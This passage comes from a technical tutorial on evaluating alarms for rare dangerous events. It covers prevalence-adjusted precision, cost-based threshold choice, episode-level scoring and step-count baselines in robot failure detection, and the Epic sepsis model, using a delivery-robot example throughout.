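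An alarm with random scores has an average precision about equal to the prevalence. A value of 0.13 would be dismal on a test set that was half dangerous, but it is 130 times the chance level on the street, where 1 trip in 1,000 is dangerous. Any report of average precision therefore needs the prevalence beside it. The two alarms compare as follows:

| Share of dangerous trips | Average precision of A | Average precision of B |
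|---|---|---|
| 5% (the team's test) | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% (the street) | 0.13 | 0.59 |

The team does not need 100,000 street trips to estimate the second row. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula that recomputes precision for any stated prevalence. If π is the prevalence in the test and π₀ the prevalence of interest, then

adjusted precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + k × false alarms), where k = π(1 − π₀) ÷ (π₀(1 − π))

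For the robot, π is 5% and π₀ is 0.1%, so each false alarm in the test counts as k ≈ 52.6 false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, alarm A catches 10 of the 20 dangerous trips in the test and sounds on about 3.8 of the 380 safe ones. The adjusted precision is therefore 10 ÷ (10 + 52.6 × 3.8), or 4.8%. The precision formula gives the same value for the street. The adjusted average precision is the mean of the adjusted precisions over all the dangerous trips.

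Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They compared it with a more cumbersome method, which was to discard random transactions until the share of fraud was right and repeat this 1,000 times. The results were nearly the same. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) applied a similar correction to an alarm for intensive care. Its data came from two sources with different shares of emergencies, so without the correction, a worse result on one source could have meant either that the alarm was worse there or that emergencies were rarer.

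Skipping this step can lead a team to overestimate precision. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's precision averaged 95.5% across two data pools, each with at least 82% positives. In a third pool, with 10.5% positives, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. This was a fairly easy test of the formula, because the prediction used the third pool's own recall, which a team would not know before deployment.

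*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) proposes plotting the precision of one operating point against prevalence, on a logarithmic axis, when the street prevalence is uncertain. Readers can then look up the precision at the prevalence that applies to them.

However it is adjusted, average precision still averages over all levels of recall, including many at which nobody would run the alarm, and it still has no simple meaning like the AUC's, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

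### Expected cost and net benefit

All the measures so far leave the costs of mistakes unstated. Suppose one missed dangerous trip is as bad as K false alarms. Counting a false alarm as 1, and assuming that the robot avoids every collision it receives a warning of, the expected cost per trip is

expected cost = prevalence × (1 − recall) × K + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

The team calculates this for every threshold and keeps the lowest value. For 100,000 street trips, the two alarms cost:

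| One miss is as bad as | Alarm A | Alarm B | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 5,900 | 3,400 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 24,500 | 20,400 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 58,700 | 82,800 | 1,000,000 |

B is the better alarm until a miss is as bad as about 2,200 false alarms, and A is better beyond that. The best threshold also changes with how bad a miss is. For A, it gives a false alarm rate of 1.6% in the first row and 43% in the last. A robot that sounded its alarm on every trip would have no misses and a total of 99,900 false alarms in each row, so both alarms beat that policy even when misses are weighted very heavily.

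Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which counts gains instead of losses:

net benefit = prevalence × recall − (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate ÷ K

In the ovarian tumour study, doctors accept up to nine needless major operations to treat one malignant tumour properly, so K is 9. Among 894 patients, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones. Its net benefit is (414 − 164 ÷ 9) ÷ 894, or 0.44. Giving every patient major surgery would have a net benefit of (434 − 460 ÷ 9) ÷ 894, or 0.43. The model had an AUC of 0.91, but at this threshold it was only slightly better than operating on everyone, because about half the patients had cancer.

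Net benefit requires a score that is a probability, because the threshold for acting is fixed at 1 ÷ (1 + K), which is 10% for ADNEX. Wrong probabilities therefore lower a model's net benefit. Expected cost is calculated at the best threshold, so the score only needs to rank cases. Many robot alarms measure something like disagreement between plans, which is not a probability, so expected cost fits them better.

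Choosing K is difficult, and few teams would happily publish how many needless stops equal one injured pedestrian. But every threshold implies a value of K, whether or not it is stated. A range is usually enough. The doctors consulted about ADNEX gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to values of K from 19 down to 1.5. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives scores that average the loss over such a range and leave out ratios that nobody considers plausible. For the robot, showing results across the whole range would be more informative than an average, because the better alarm changes within it.

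Calculating expected cost also requires knowing how common the event is on the street. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found in medical imaging experiments that estimates of expected cost adjusted for the new prevalence stayed stable even when the prevalence figure used was somewhat wrong.

These measures are still unusual. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the evaluation methods in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, was the most common measure at two of them, and the AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference.

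### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers follow a simpler rule and use the precision-recall curve, or the area under it, when positives are rare. The choice of measure does matter in that case. Siblini and colleagues compared how different measures ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets. Most of the datasets were fairly balanced, and the measures largely agreed on those. On the four datasets with less than 1% positives, the measures often disagreed about the best model.

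Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known case for the rule. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUC of 0.8, one of which ranked more of its positives at the very top. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the other classifier had raised 1,600 false alarms by the time it found half the positives, so its precision was about 24%. The difference between the two was obvious in the precision-recall plot.

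They found the same in real data, with programs that search genomes for a type of small gene. On a test set with 111 genes among more than 13,000 candidates, the program RNAmicro had the best AUC, 0.886, but its precision-recall area was only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. A biologist who can check only a few dozen candidates would probably prefer MiRFinder.

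Later papers treat this argument as a general rule. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the claim that the precision-recall area is more informative when classes are highly imbalanced. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), a paper on industrial faults, explains that this is because precision ignores true negatives. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) uses the precision-recall area to select which version of its classifier to test.

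McDermott and colleagues dispute the rule with two theorems. The first builds on the identity that the AUC is 1 minus the average false alarm rate at the scores of the dangerous episodes. The precision-recall area has a similar form:

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false alarm rate ÷ share of all episodes that raise an alarm)

Of the new terms, only the divisor depends on the alarm. Fewer episodes raise an alarm as the threshold rises, so the divisor shrinks, and a false alarm that has little effect at a low threshold has a large effect at a high one.

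The second theorem concerns ranking mistakes in which a safe episode sits directly above a dangerous one. Correcting any such mistake raises the AUC by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more when the mistake is nearer the top of the ranking.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Of 100 trips, two are dangerous, and the alarm ranks them 2nd and 50th. The AUC is 0.75 and average precision is 0.27. Moving the first dangerous trip from 2nd to 1st raises the AUC to 0.755 and average precision to 0.52. Moving the second from 50th to 49th also raises the AUC to 0.755, but average precision stays at 0.27.

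Now suppose the team must catch both trips. The threshold has to be low enough to include the one ranked 50th, which brings 48 false alarms. Moving that trip up one place removes a false alarm, while moving the other from 2nd to 1st nearly doubles average precision without preventing any false alarm or miss. A team that selected its alarm by average precision would therefore focus on the top of the ranking, although the number of false alarms depends on the lowest-ranked trip. McDermott and colleagues make this point about cancer screening, where a missed case is the worst mistake and thresholds are low.

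They recommend the AUC for that situation, but their theorem supports this only in part. The AUC weights all mistakes equally, so it gives no priority to those near the bottom of the ranking. Alarms A and B have the same AUC, although A is clearly better when one miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Both the false alarm rate at a required recall and the expected cost would show this directly.

B has a much higher average precision on the street, 0.59 against 0.13, but it is the right choice only for K up to about 2,200. The argument for precision-recall measures therefore holds for tasks where false alarms use up scarce attention, as in Saito and Rehmsmeier's gene search, but a task is not of this kind just because its events are rare.

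Rarity also matters, and McDermott and colleagues understate its role when they say that the use of a model matters and class imbalance does not. If K stays the same, rarer danger calls for a higher threshold. With K at 1,000, the best false alarm rate for alarm A is about 71% when 5% of trips are dangerous and 12% when 0.1% are. The top of the ranking therefore becomes more important as events become rarer, and how far up a team should look depends on both prevalence and K.

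McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the precision-recall area favours improvements in groups where positives are common. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Selecting changes by precision-recall area improved the first group's ranking and made the second group's worse, while selecting by AUC improved both. The effect was weaker and less consistent on real data, where the groups differed less. A delivery robot's alarm selected by precision-recall area might keep improving at busy crossings without improving on quiet streets.

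These details are missing from much of the literature. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the precision-recall area better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. They add that a precision-recall curve can show a future user a lot about the available trade-offs, even where the area under it is a poor basis for choosing a model.

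The AUC is a sensible main measure before anyone knows how an alarm will run. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose it to compare ways of detecting deception and similar behaviour from a model's internal signals. Their methods produce scores on different scales, so applying one threshold to all of them would have been unfair. The robot's team is past that stage because it wants to deploy an alarm on the street.

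### Fixing the threshold before the test

Every measure at a single operating point depends on how the team chose the threshold. If the team saw the test results first, it could have set the threshold just above a safe trip that happened to score high, or just below a dangerous trip that happened to score low. The reported rates then benefit from luck that will not repeat on the street.

The remedy is to divide the episodes into three sets. The team trains the alarm on the first set, chooses the threshold on the second (the calibration set), and uses the third only once, for the test. Nearly identical episodes, such as repeated trips along one route, should go into the same set.

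Setting a threshold to limit false alarms requires only safe calibration episodes. The team sorts their scores and puts the threshold near the top. If the limit is 5% and the team leaves 5% of the calibration scores above the threshold, the true false alarm rate will exceed the limit about half the time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore sets the threshold higher, to give 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. In its test on refusals, which used 372 safe calibration requests, this stricter rule left 11 scores above the threshold instead of 18. One of the alarms then had a false alarm rate of 1.8% on the test data. In another setting, the researchers had only 23 safe calibration cases, too few to certify any threshold, so they kept the alarm off.

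To set a threshold for a required recall, the team uses the dangerous episodes in the calibration set. SkillScreen's thresholds, chosen for 99% recall on separate validation data, gave 98.7% to 99.1% recall on the test data. Scores from the training data are a much worse guide, because an alarm tends to separate the examples it was trained on better than new ones. Bougaham and Frénay (2025), in *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications*, trained a detector to miss no positives and set the threshold at the lowest score of any positive in the training data. It therefore missed none in that data, but on new data from six sources it caught 92.5% of positives on average, with a false alarm rate of 20.4%.

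If the team can state K, it can choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss on the calibration set, using the street prevalence in the formula. Automatic rules with no explicit weight for misses against false alarms usually imply one. A popular rule maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false alarm rate. For alarm A, this gives a recall of 88% and a false alarm rate of 12%. That threshold is best on the street only if one miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, and best at the 5% prevalence of the team's test only if one miss is as bad as 19 false alarms.

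Another common rule maximises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) lists F1 among the measures that change with prevalence even when recall and the false alarm rate do not. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) simulated events with probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million and found that the thresholds that maximise F1 and similar scores drift towards extremes where the alarm always sounds or never does. Nikolopoulos's alternative keeps the threshold steady, but it assumes that a miss is worse the rarer the event is. That may hold for a financial crisis, but a collision with a pedestrian is equally bad however rare it is.

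An alarm rule can use more than one threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calculates one score for how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and another for how uncertain its next actions are. Raising an alarm only when both scores exceeded their thresholds still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than raising one when either did. The paper suggests the either-score rule, which is more sensitive, for robots that could injure people. A team also has to choose between the rules before the test, because trying both on the test data and reporting the better one is a form of tuning on that data.

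Even a properly chosen threshold may not hold on new data. The small neural network that Abbasi and colleagues tested caught 68% of hijacked sessions with a threshold meant to catch 80%. In the AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate within 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, so the calibration cases must have differed from the test cases. The team should report the target along with the recall and false alarm rate that the locked threshold achieved in the test. A large gap between the target and the result is an early warning that these rates may shift again in use.

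## Scoring alarms over whole episodes

The delivery robot's recall of 50% and false alarm rate of 1% are shares of trips, but its alarm computes a new score many times per trip. Suppose each trip in our invented example has 1,000 time steps, one per second. The team can count steps, trips or hours of driving. The alarm's false alarm rate changes with that choice, and often its AUC does too.

### Steps, trips and hours

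A false alarm rate of 0.1% per step looks excellent. If the steps are independent, the rate for a whole trip is

false alarm rate per trip = 1 − (1 − false alarm rate per step)^(number of steps)

If an alarm sounds on 0.1% of safe steps, independently at each step, a safe trip of 1,000 steps has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, chance of at least one false alarm. To limit false alarms to 1% of safe trips, the alarm could sound on only about 1 safe step in 100,000.

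Real steps are not independent, because a robot that sees something odd usually still sees it a second later. If the score stayed the same for ten steps at a time, a trip would have only 100 separate chances of a false alarm, and 9.5% of safe trips would have one. Safe trips would still average one alarm step each, but those steps would be bunched into fewer trips. If the score never changed within a trip, only 0.1% of safe trips would have a false alarm. Dependence can also increase the share of trips with a false alarm. If an alarm reacts to the jolt of the motor starting for one step on every trip, its false alarm rate is 0.1% per step and 100% per trip.

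A team therefore can't calculate the rate per trip from the rate per step. It has to use whole trips both to measure the rate and to set the threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares two ways of setting thresholds from successful episodes. The first takes the highest score from each episode and puts the threshold near the top of those values, which limits false alarms per episode. The second sets a separate threshold for each time step from the scores at that step, which limits false alarms only per step. With the same target rates, between 1% and 10%, the first method gave false alarms in 13% of successful test episodes and the second in 35%. Both exceeded the targets, probably in part because the test included altered scenes that the calibration episodes did not. But the second method caught more failures, 91% against 59%.

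A false alarm rate per hour is more useful to the people who answer the alarms than a rate per trip. At one step per second, 100 trips take about 28 hours, so a false alarm rate of 1% per trip means one false alarm in about 28 hours of driving. An hourly rate also makes it easier to compare robots whose trips differ in length, since longer trips have more chances for a false alarm. Calculating it requires a rule for what counts as one alarm, because a score that stays above the threshold for 30 seconds could count as one alarm or as 30. It is sensible to report false alarms per hour of safe driving but still measure recall per dangerous trip.

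Prevalence also depends on whether we count trips or steps. On the street, 1 trip in 1,000 is dangerous. If danger is visible only in the last ten seconds before a collision, only 10 steps in a million are dangerous, or 1 in 100,000. Precision per step is therefore not comparable to precision per trip. The 1,000 steps from one trip are also not independent tests, so uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole episodes.

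### Turning many scores into one

Computing AUC over trips requires one score per trip. If a trip has scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, that single score could be the maximum (0.9), the last value (0.2) or the sum (2.0).

The maximum suits most alarms, which sound as soon as any step reaches a fixed threshold. Such an alarm sounds on exactly the trips whose maximum reaches that threshold, so the ROC curve drawn from the maxima gives its recall and false alarm rate at every threshold. The last value suits a program that reviews finished sessions, but it is a poor choice for a live alarm because it leaves out the warning at 0.9 and, on a dangerous trip, may come from after the collision.

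Adding up scores over several steps detects trouble that is mild but persistent. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* sums scores over a sliding window of recent steps. With only the current step's score, the alarm sounded on most successful episodes. Summing all the scores since the start sometimes improved accuracy, but the warnings came much later. This full sum did best on tasks where failed episodes lasted much longer than successful ones, and the paper concludes that it detected failures mainly by their length.

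A trip's maximum score also depends on its length. Suppose an alarm gives each step a random score, and dangerous trips have 2,000 steps while safe ones have 1,000. In any pair of one dangerous and one safe trip, the highest of the 3,000 scores is equally likely to be at any step, so it falls in the dangerous trip two times out of three. The alarm therefore has an AUC of 0.67, even though its scores are unrelated to danger.

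The bias can also make a good alarm look worse than it is. If a collision ends the trip, dangerous trips may be shorter than safe ones. With half as many steps, they would have the higher maximum in only a third of pairs, and the random alarm's AUC would be 0.33.

### Warnings that come in time

A recall based on the maximum gives full credit for a warning one step before the crash, or even after it. Many robotics papers therefore report a detection time as well. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime*, this is

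detection time = step of the first alarm ÷ maximum episode length

averaged over the failed episodes that the alarm caught. A low value means early warnings, but it is easy to get one by sounding the alarm at everything. One variant in the paper had an average detection time of 0.02, almost perfect, and raised false alarms on 95% of successful episodes.

The paper's answer is a measure that combines timing with accuracy. It starts from balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe episodes without an alarm. It then replaces the full point for each caught failure with 1 minus the detection time. The paper's name for this is timestep-wise accuracy, and others call it time-weighted accuracy:

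time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average credit per dangerous episode + share of safe episodes without an alarm)

A missed dangerous episode scores 0. At its 1% false alarm rate, the delivery robot's alarm has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.50 + 0.99), or 0.745. If its correct warnings come on average 60% of the way through the longest trip, they score 0.4 on average, and time-weighted accuracy is ½ × (0.50 × 0.4 + 0.99), or about 0.60. An alarm that always sounds at the first step scores 0.5, and so does one that never sounds.

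Time-weighted accuracy rewards alarms for being early relative to the length of the episode, but the robot needs only enough time to respond. If it takes two seconds to brake, a warning three seconds before a collision is as good as one three minutes before, and a warning one second before is useless. To score whether an alarm left enough time, someone must record when the event happened.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for robot arms in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They released 3,180 annotated episodes and defined the failure time as the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets so stuck that someone needs to intervene. A failed episode counts towards their "early" recall only if the alarm comes no later than that moment. They also suspected that an alarm trained on readings taken after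 a failure would learn to recognise failures that had already happened instead of predicting them. Training on the steps before the failure improved early detection.

The delivery robot's team could set a deadline by subtracting the robot's braking time from the time of the collision, then ignore every score after it. If three of the ten warnings in the team's test came after the deadline, recall would drop from 50% to 35%, and the false alarm rate would not change.

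### A step counter that looks like a failure detector

Robotics tests often stop an episode as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed episode runs until a time limit. Failed episodes therefore almost always last longer, so any score that rises with time will separate them from successes.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well an alarm can score this way. They built a "clock", an alarm whose score is the number of steps since the start of the episode. It uses no data from cameras or other sensors and no information about the robot's actions. They ran it through the same calibration, thresholds and scoring as published failure detectors. Calibration uses successful episodes, so the clock sounds once an episode outlasts all or nearly all of them, depending on the type of threshold.

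Their main audit used FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime*, on its five tasks:

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
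| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or beat the detector's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. The difference was largest on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. All 198 failed test episodes ran to the limit of 38 steps, but only about 1% of the 102 successful ones did. Both alarms caught nearly every failure, but the detector also sounded on 56% of the successful episodes, compared with 6% for the clock.

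Counting steps gives a balanced accuracy of 0.971 on this test, so the detector's 0.712 is no evidence that its cameras and action data contributed anything. This does not show that the detector itself works by measuring time. At one typical setting, about four in five of its correct alarms on PushT came before the point by which 95% of the successful calibration episodes had finished. Using time would also be reasonable, since a robot that is taking unusually long may well be in trouble.

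#### The upper bound from lengths alone

Li and colleagues also derived the best balanced accuracy that any alarm based only on the step number could reach. Such an alarm sounds at some fixed step, and it sounds in exactly those episodes that last longer. Its recall is the share of failed episodes still running after that step. The share of safe episodes without an alarm is the share of successful episodes that have ended by then. Averaging the two and choosing the best step gives

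highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)

where D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successful episodes that have ended and the share of failed episodes that have ended. If both kinds have the same lengths, D is 0 and the bound is 0.5. If every success ends before any failure does, D is 1 and so is the bound.

Calculating this bound takes only a list of episode lengths and outcomes, so it can be done before running any detector. Li and colleagues calculated it for 25 published sets of robot episodes and found that it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, successful episodes also mostly ran to the time limit. A high bound shows how much duration could explain, but an actual clock may do worse. On the stacking task the bound was 0.99, but the clock never sounded because its threshold, set from the successful calibration episodes, was too late.

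One of the audited sets comes from Agia's chair-pushing robot, whose alarm caught 8 of 10 failures with one false alarm, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Successful runs ended between steps 12 and 24, and failed ones between steps 40 and 84. The clock sounded at step 24 and caught all 10 failures with two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With 20 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the test provides no evidence that the alarm does better than the clock.

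#### Changing only the stopping rule

The audits used old data, in which failed and successful episodes could differ in many ways. To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues followed a plan fixed in advance and ran 816 new simulated episodes with GR00T N1.7, a trained robot policy that they left unchanged. When every episode ran for the same number of steps, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.500, no better than chance. When successful episodes stopped at success, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.965. The 95% interval for the increase of 0.465 is 0.446 to 0.481.

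This is strong evidence, because nothing changed except the stopping rule. New tests could avoid the problem by letting every episode run for the same time, whatever happens. That is easy in simulation but less easy with a real robot, which may have nothing sensible to do after it has finished.

#### How far time-weighted accuracy helps

The clock did not score significantly higher than the detector in time-weighted accuracy on any of the five tasks, and it scored clearly lower on stacking and pretzel folding. This is because the clock has to wait until most successful episodes are over, and the measure deducts credit for waiting.

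A time-weighted accuracy of 0.55 or 0.6 does not by itself rule out an alarm that merely counts steps. From the episode lengths, Li and colleagues calculated the highest time-weighted accuracy that a rule based on the step number could reach. It was 0.646 on stacking, compared with the detector's 0.617, and 0.570 on PushT, compared with 0.554. Nobody could be sure of reaching these accuracies in deployment, because finding the best step for such a rule requires knowing the lengths of the test episodes.

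### Comparing episodes at the same step

Comparing only episodes that are still running at the same moment removes the effect of length more directly. Statisticians who study survival after medical treatment call this landmark analysis. Li and colleagues chose landmarks at a quarter, half and three quarters of each task's maximum length. At each landmark, they dropped the episodes that had already ended and checked whether the alarm had sounded yet in the rest. The clock gives the same output for all of these episodes, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

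On PushT, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.533 at the quarter mark, compared with 0.712 over full episodes, and it did not clearly beat chance at any landmark. On sorting and stacking, it beat chance at the quarter mark, with balanced accuracies of 0.547 and 0.601. These values are modest, but they reflect information beyond elapsed time.

The same method works for the AUC, by taking each episode's highest score up to the landmark. In the GR00T episodes, Li and colleagues tested an alarm that measures how unfamiliar the camera images look. Scored by its maximum over whole episodes, the alarm had an AUC of 0.905, while the clock had 1.000. At the three landmarks, where the clock falls to 0.5, the image alarm (now scored by its latest value) still had AUCs of 0.731, 0.759 and 0.682. So the images carried a signal, though perhaps one that the robot's other data already contained. In a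 separate test of 1,248 episodes, adding images to an alarm that already used the robot's position and actions raised the AUC by only 0.0035, less than the 0.02 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest gain worth having.

Landmarks have two drawbacks. The set of episodes changes from one landmark to the next, and late landmarks include only the slowest successes, which may be unusual. Landmarks also leave fewer episodes to score. Li and colleagues required at least five successes and five failures at each landmark, but the chair-pushing robot had only two successes left at the quarter mark.

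SAFE, another failure detector in the audit, instead cuts all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one. This rule keeps every episode but discards most of the recording. On four of FIPER's five tasks, only 16% to 24% of the maximum length would remain, and many failures may not have begun to show by then.

The cut can change an AUC substantially. In SAFE's data from ten simulated tasks, every failure ran to the limit of 104 steps and no success did, so elapsed time alone had an AUC of 1.00. An alarm based on how improbable the policy's outputs were had an AUC of 0.88 on full episodes and 0.63 after the cut.

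### Pooling tasks with different failure rates

After the cut, all episodes of one task have the same length, so the clock can't distinguish a failure from a success within a task. When Li and colleagues pooled SAFE's ten tasks, the clock still had an AUC of 0.587, because cut-off lengths and failure rates differed between tasks. In one task all 50 episodes failed and the cut-off was the full 104 steps, so the clock gave its highest score to 50 failures. Without that task, the clock's AUC was 0.45.

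The delivery robot shows how this works. Suppose its 400 test trips consist of 200 on a busy route, 18 of them dangerous, and 200 on a quiet route, 2 of them dangerous. A useless alarm scores 1 on every busy trip and 0 on every quiet one. The 7,600 pairs divide as follows:

| Dangerous trip | Safe trip | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy route | Quiet route | 18 × 198 = 3,564 | 3,564 |
| Busy route | Busy route | 18 × 182 = 3,276 | 1,638 |
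| Quiet route | Quiet route | 2 × 198 = 396 | 198 |
| Quiet route | Busy route | 2 × 182 = 364 | 0 |

The total is 5,400 points, which gives an AUC of 0.71. Within either route the AUC is 0.5, because all the pairs are ties. The alarm's scores distinguish the more dangerous route from the safer one, which could help someone plan routes, but they don't show when the robot should brake.

In SAFE's data, scoring each episode by its task's failure rate, estimated from other episodes, gave a pooled AUC of 0.843. One of the published alarm scores, which was based on what the robot was doing, had a pooled AUC of 0.634.

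The usual remedy is to calculate the AUC within each task and average the results. This requires leaving out tasks in which nearly every episode has the same outcome, which can itself change the result. For the alarm score with a pooled AUC of 0.634 over all ten tasks, seven tasks had at least five failures and five successes. On those seven, the pooled AUC was 0.586 and the average of the per-task AUCs was 0.583. Most of the drop from 0.634 to 0.583 therefore came from leaving out three tasks. A fair comparison of pooled and averaged AUCs has to use the same tasks for both.

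### The Epic sepsis alarm

Hospitals had these problems with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model computes a score every 15 or 20 minutes during a patient's hospital stay. Each stay is an episode, and a stay with sepsis is a dangerous episode.

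In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of them with sepsis. Scored per stay, its AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At the threshold in use, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Part of the disagreement with Epic was over what to count as sepsis and when. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the team considered its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, imprecise.

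Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much depended on the cut-off time. They took the highest score of each of 77,582 stays at the same hospital, but varied how late in the stay a score could count:

| Scores counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
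| Only before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, these signs appeared before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from scores computed after doctors had noticed the problem. Before that, it ranked patients no better than chance. In the last row, the model also has less data per patient, which may account for some of the drop.

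Epic released a second version in 2022, and its results depend on the unit as well. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored it in two ways on the same 31,951 stays near Boston:

- Per stay, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one.
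- Per prediction, they looked at each hour separately. They took the highest score of the previous two hours for every patient still in hospital, checked who developed sepsis in the next eight hours, and averaged the hourly results. The AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The second method is close to a landmark analysis, because it compares patients at the same point in their stay. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method is biased in the model's favour. That method ignores false alerts that septic patients received more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had short stays, with a median of under five hours, which left less time for a false alert. But the per-prediction figure depends on the choice of two hours and eight hours and measures something different, so it can't simply be taken as the true one.

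They also simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after it sounds, a common way to reduce the burden of alerts. The AUC per prediction then fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced the alarm when some patients were about to develop sepsis.

Scoring per stay does not always raise a model's AUC. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Scoring every hour gave an AUC of 0.67, and taking each stay's highest score gave a similar one. A single score six hours before onset gave 0.61. Before taking the highest scores, the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the time to onset in patients with sepsis. With full records, this AUC was lower, probably because patients without sepsis had more chances of a high score by luck.

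The second Epic model seems better than the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 227,091 stays in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version on its own patients. The new version's AUC per stay was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

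The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86 when each prediction was scored on whether sepsis began in the next four hours. This was a smaller drop than in Boston, where the hospitals used an untuned version and the researchers compared patients hour by hour. Precision fell much more than the AUC. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases per stay, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, but only 2% to 4% of the individual high scores came within four hours of its onset. The precision per patient matters to a hospital that puts patients on a watch list once, while the precision per score matters to a nurse who has to respond each time. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

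## How few dangerous events limit what an AUC can show

The delivery robot's AUC of 0.95 comes from 7,600 pairs of trips, but those pairs contain only 20 dangerous trips, each paired with the same 380 safe trips. Moving one dangerous trip from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 1/20, or 0.05, while moving one safe trip from the bottom to the top would lower it by only 1/380, or less than 0.003. The precision of an AUC therefore depends mainly on the size of the smaller class, which is usually the dangerous one.

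### The standard error

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value over many repetitions of the study. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the AUC. With A for the AUC, D for the number of dangerous episodes and S for the number of safe ones, it is

standard error = √[ (A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) ÷ (D × S) ]

Q₁ is the probability that two random dangerous episodes both score higher than a random safe one. Q₂ is the probability that one random dangerous episode scores higher than two random safe ones. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions, which a team planning a test doesn't know. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by assuming exponential distributions:

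Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

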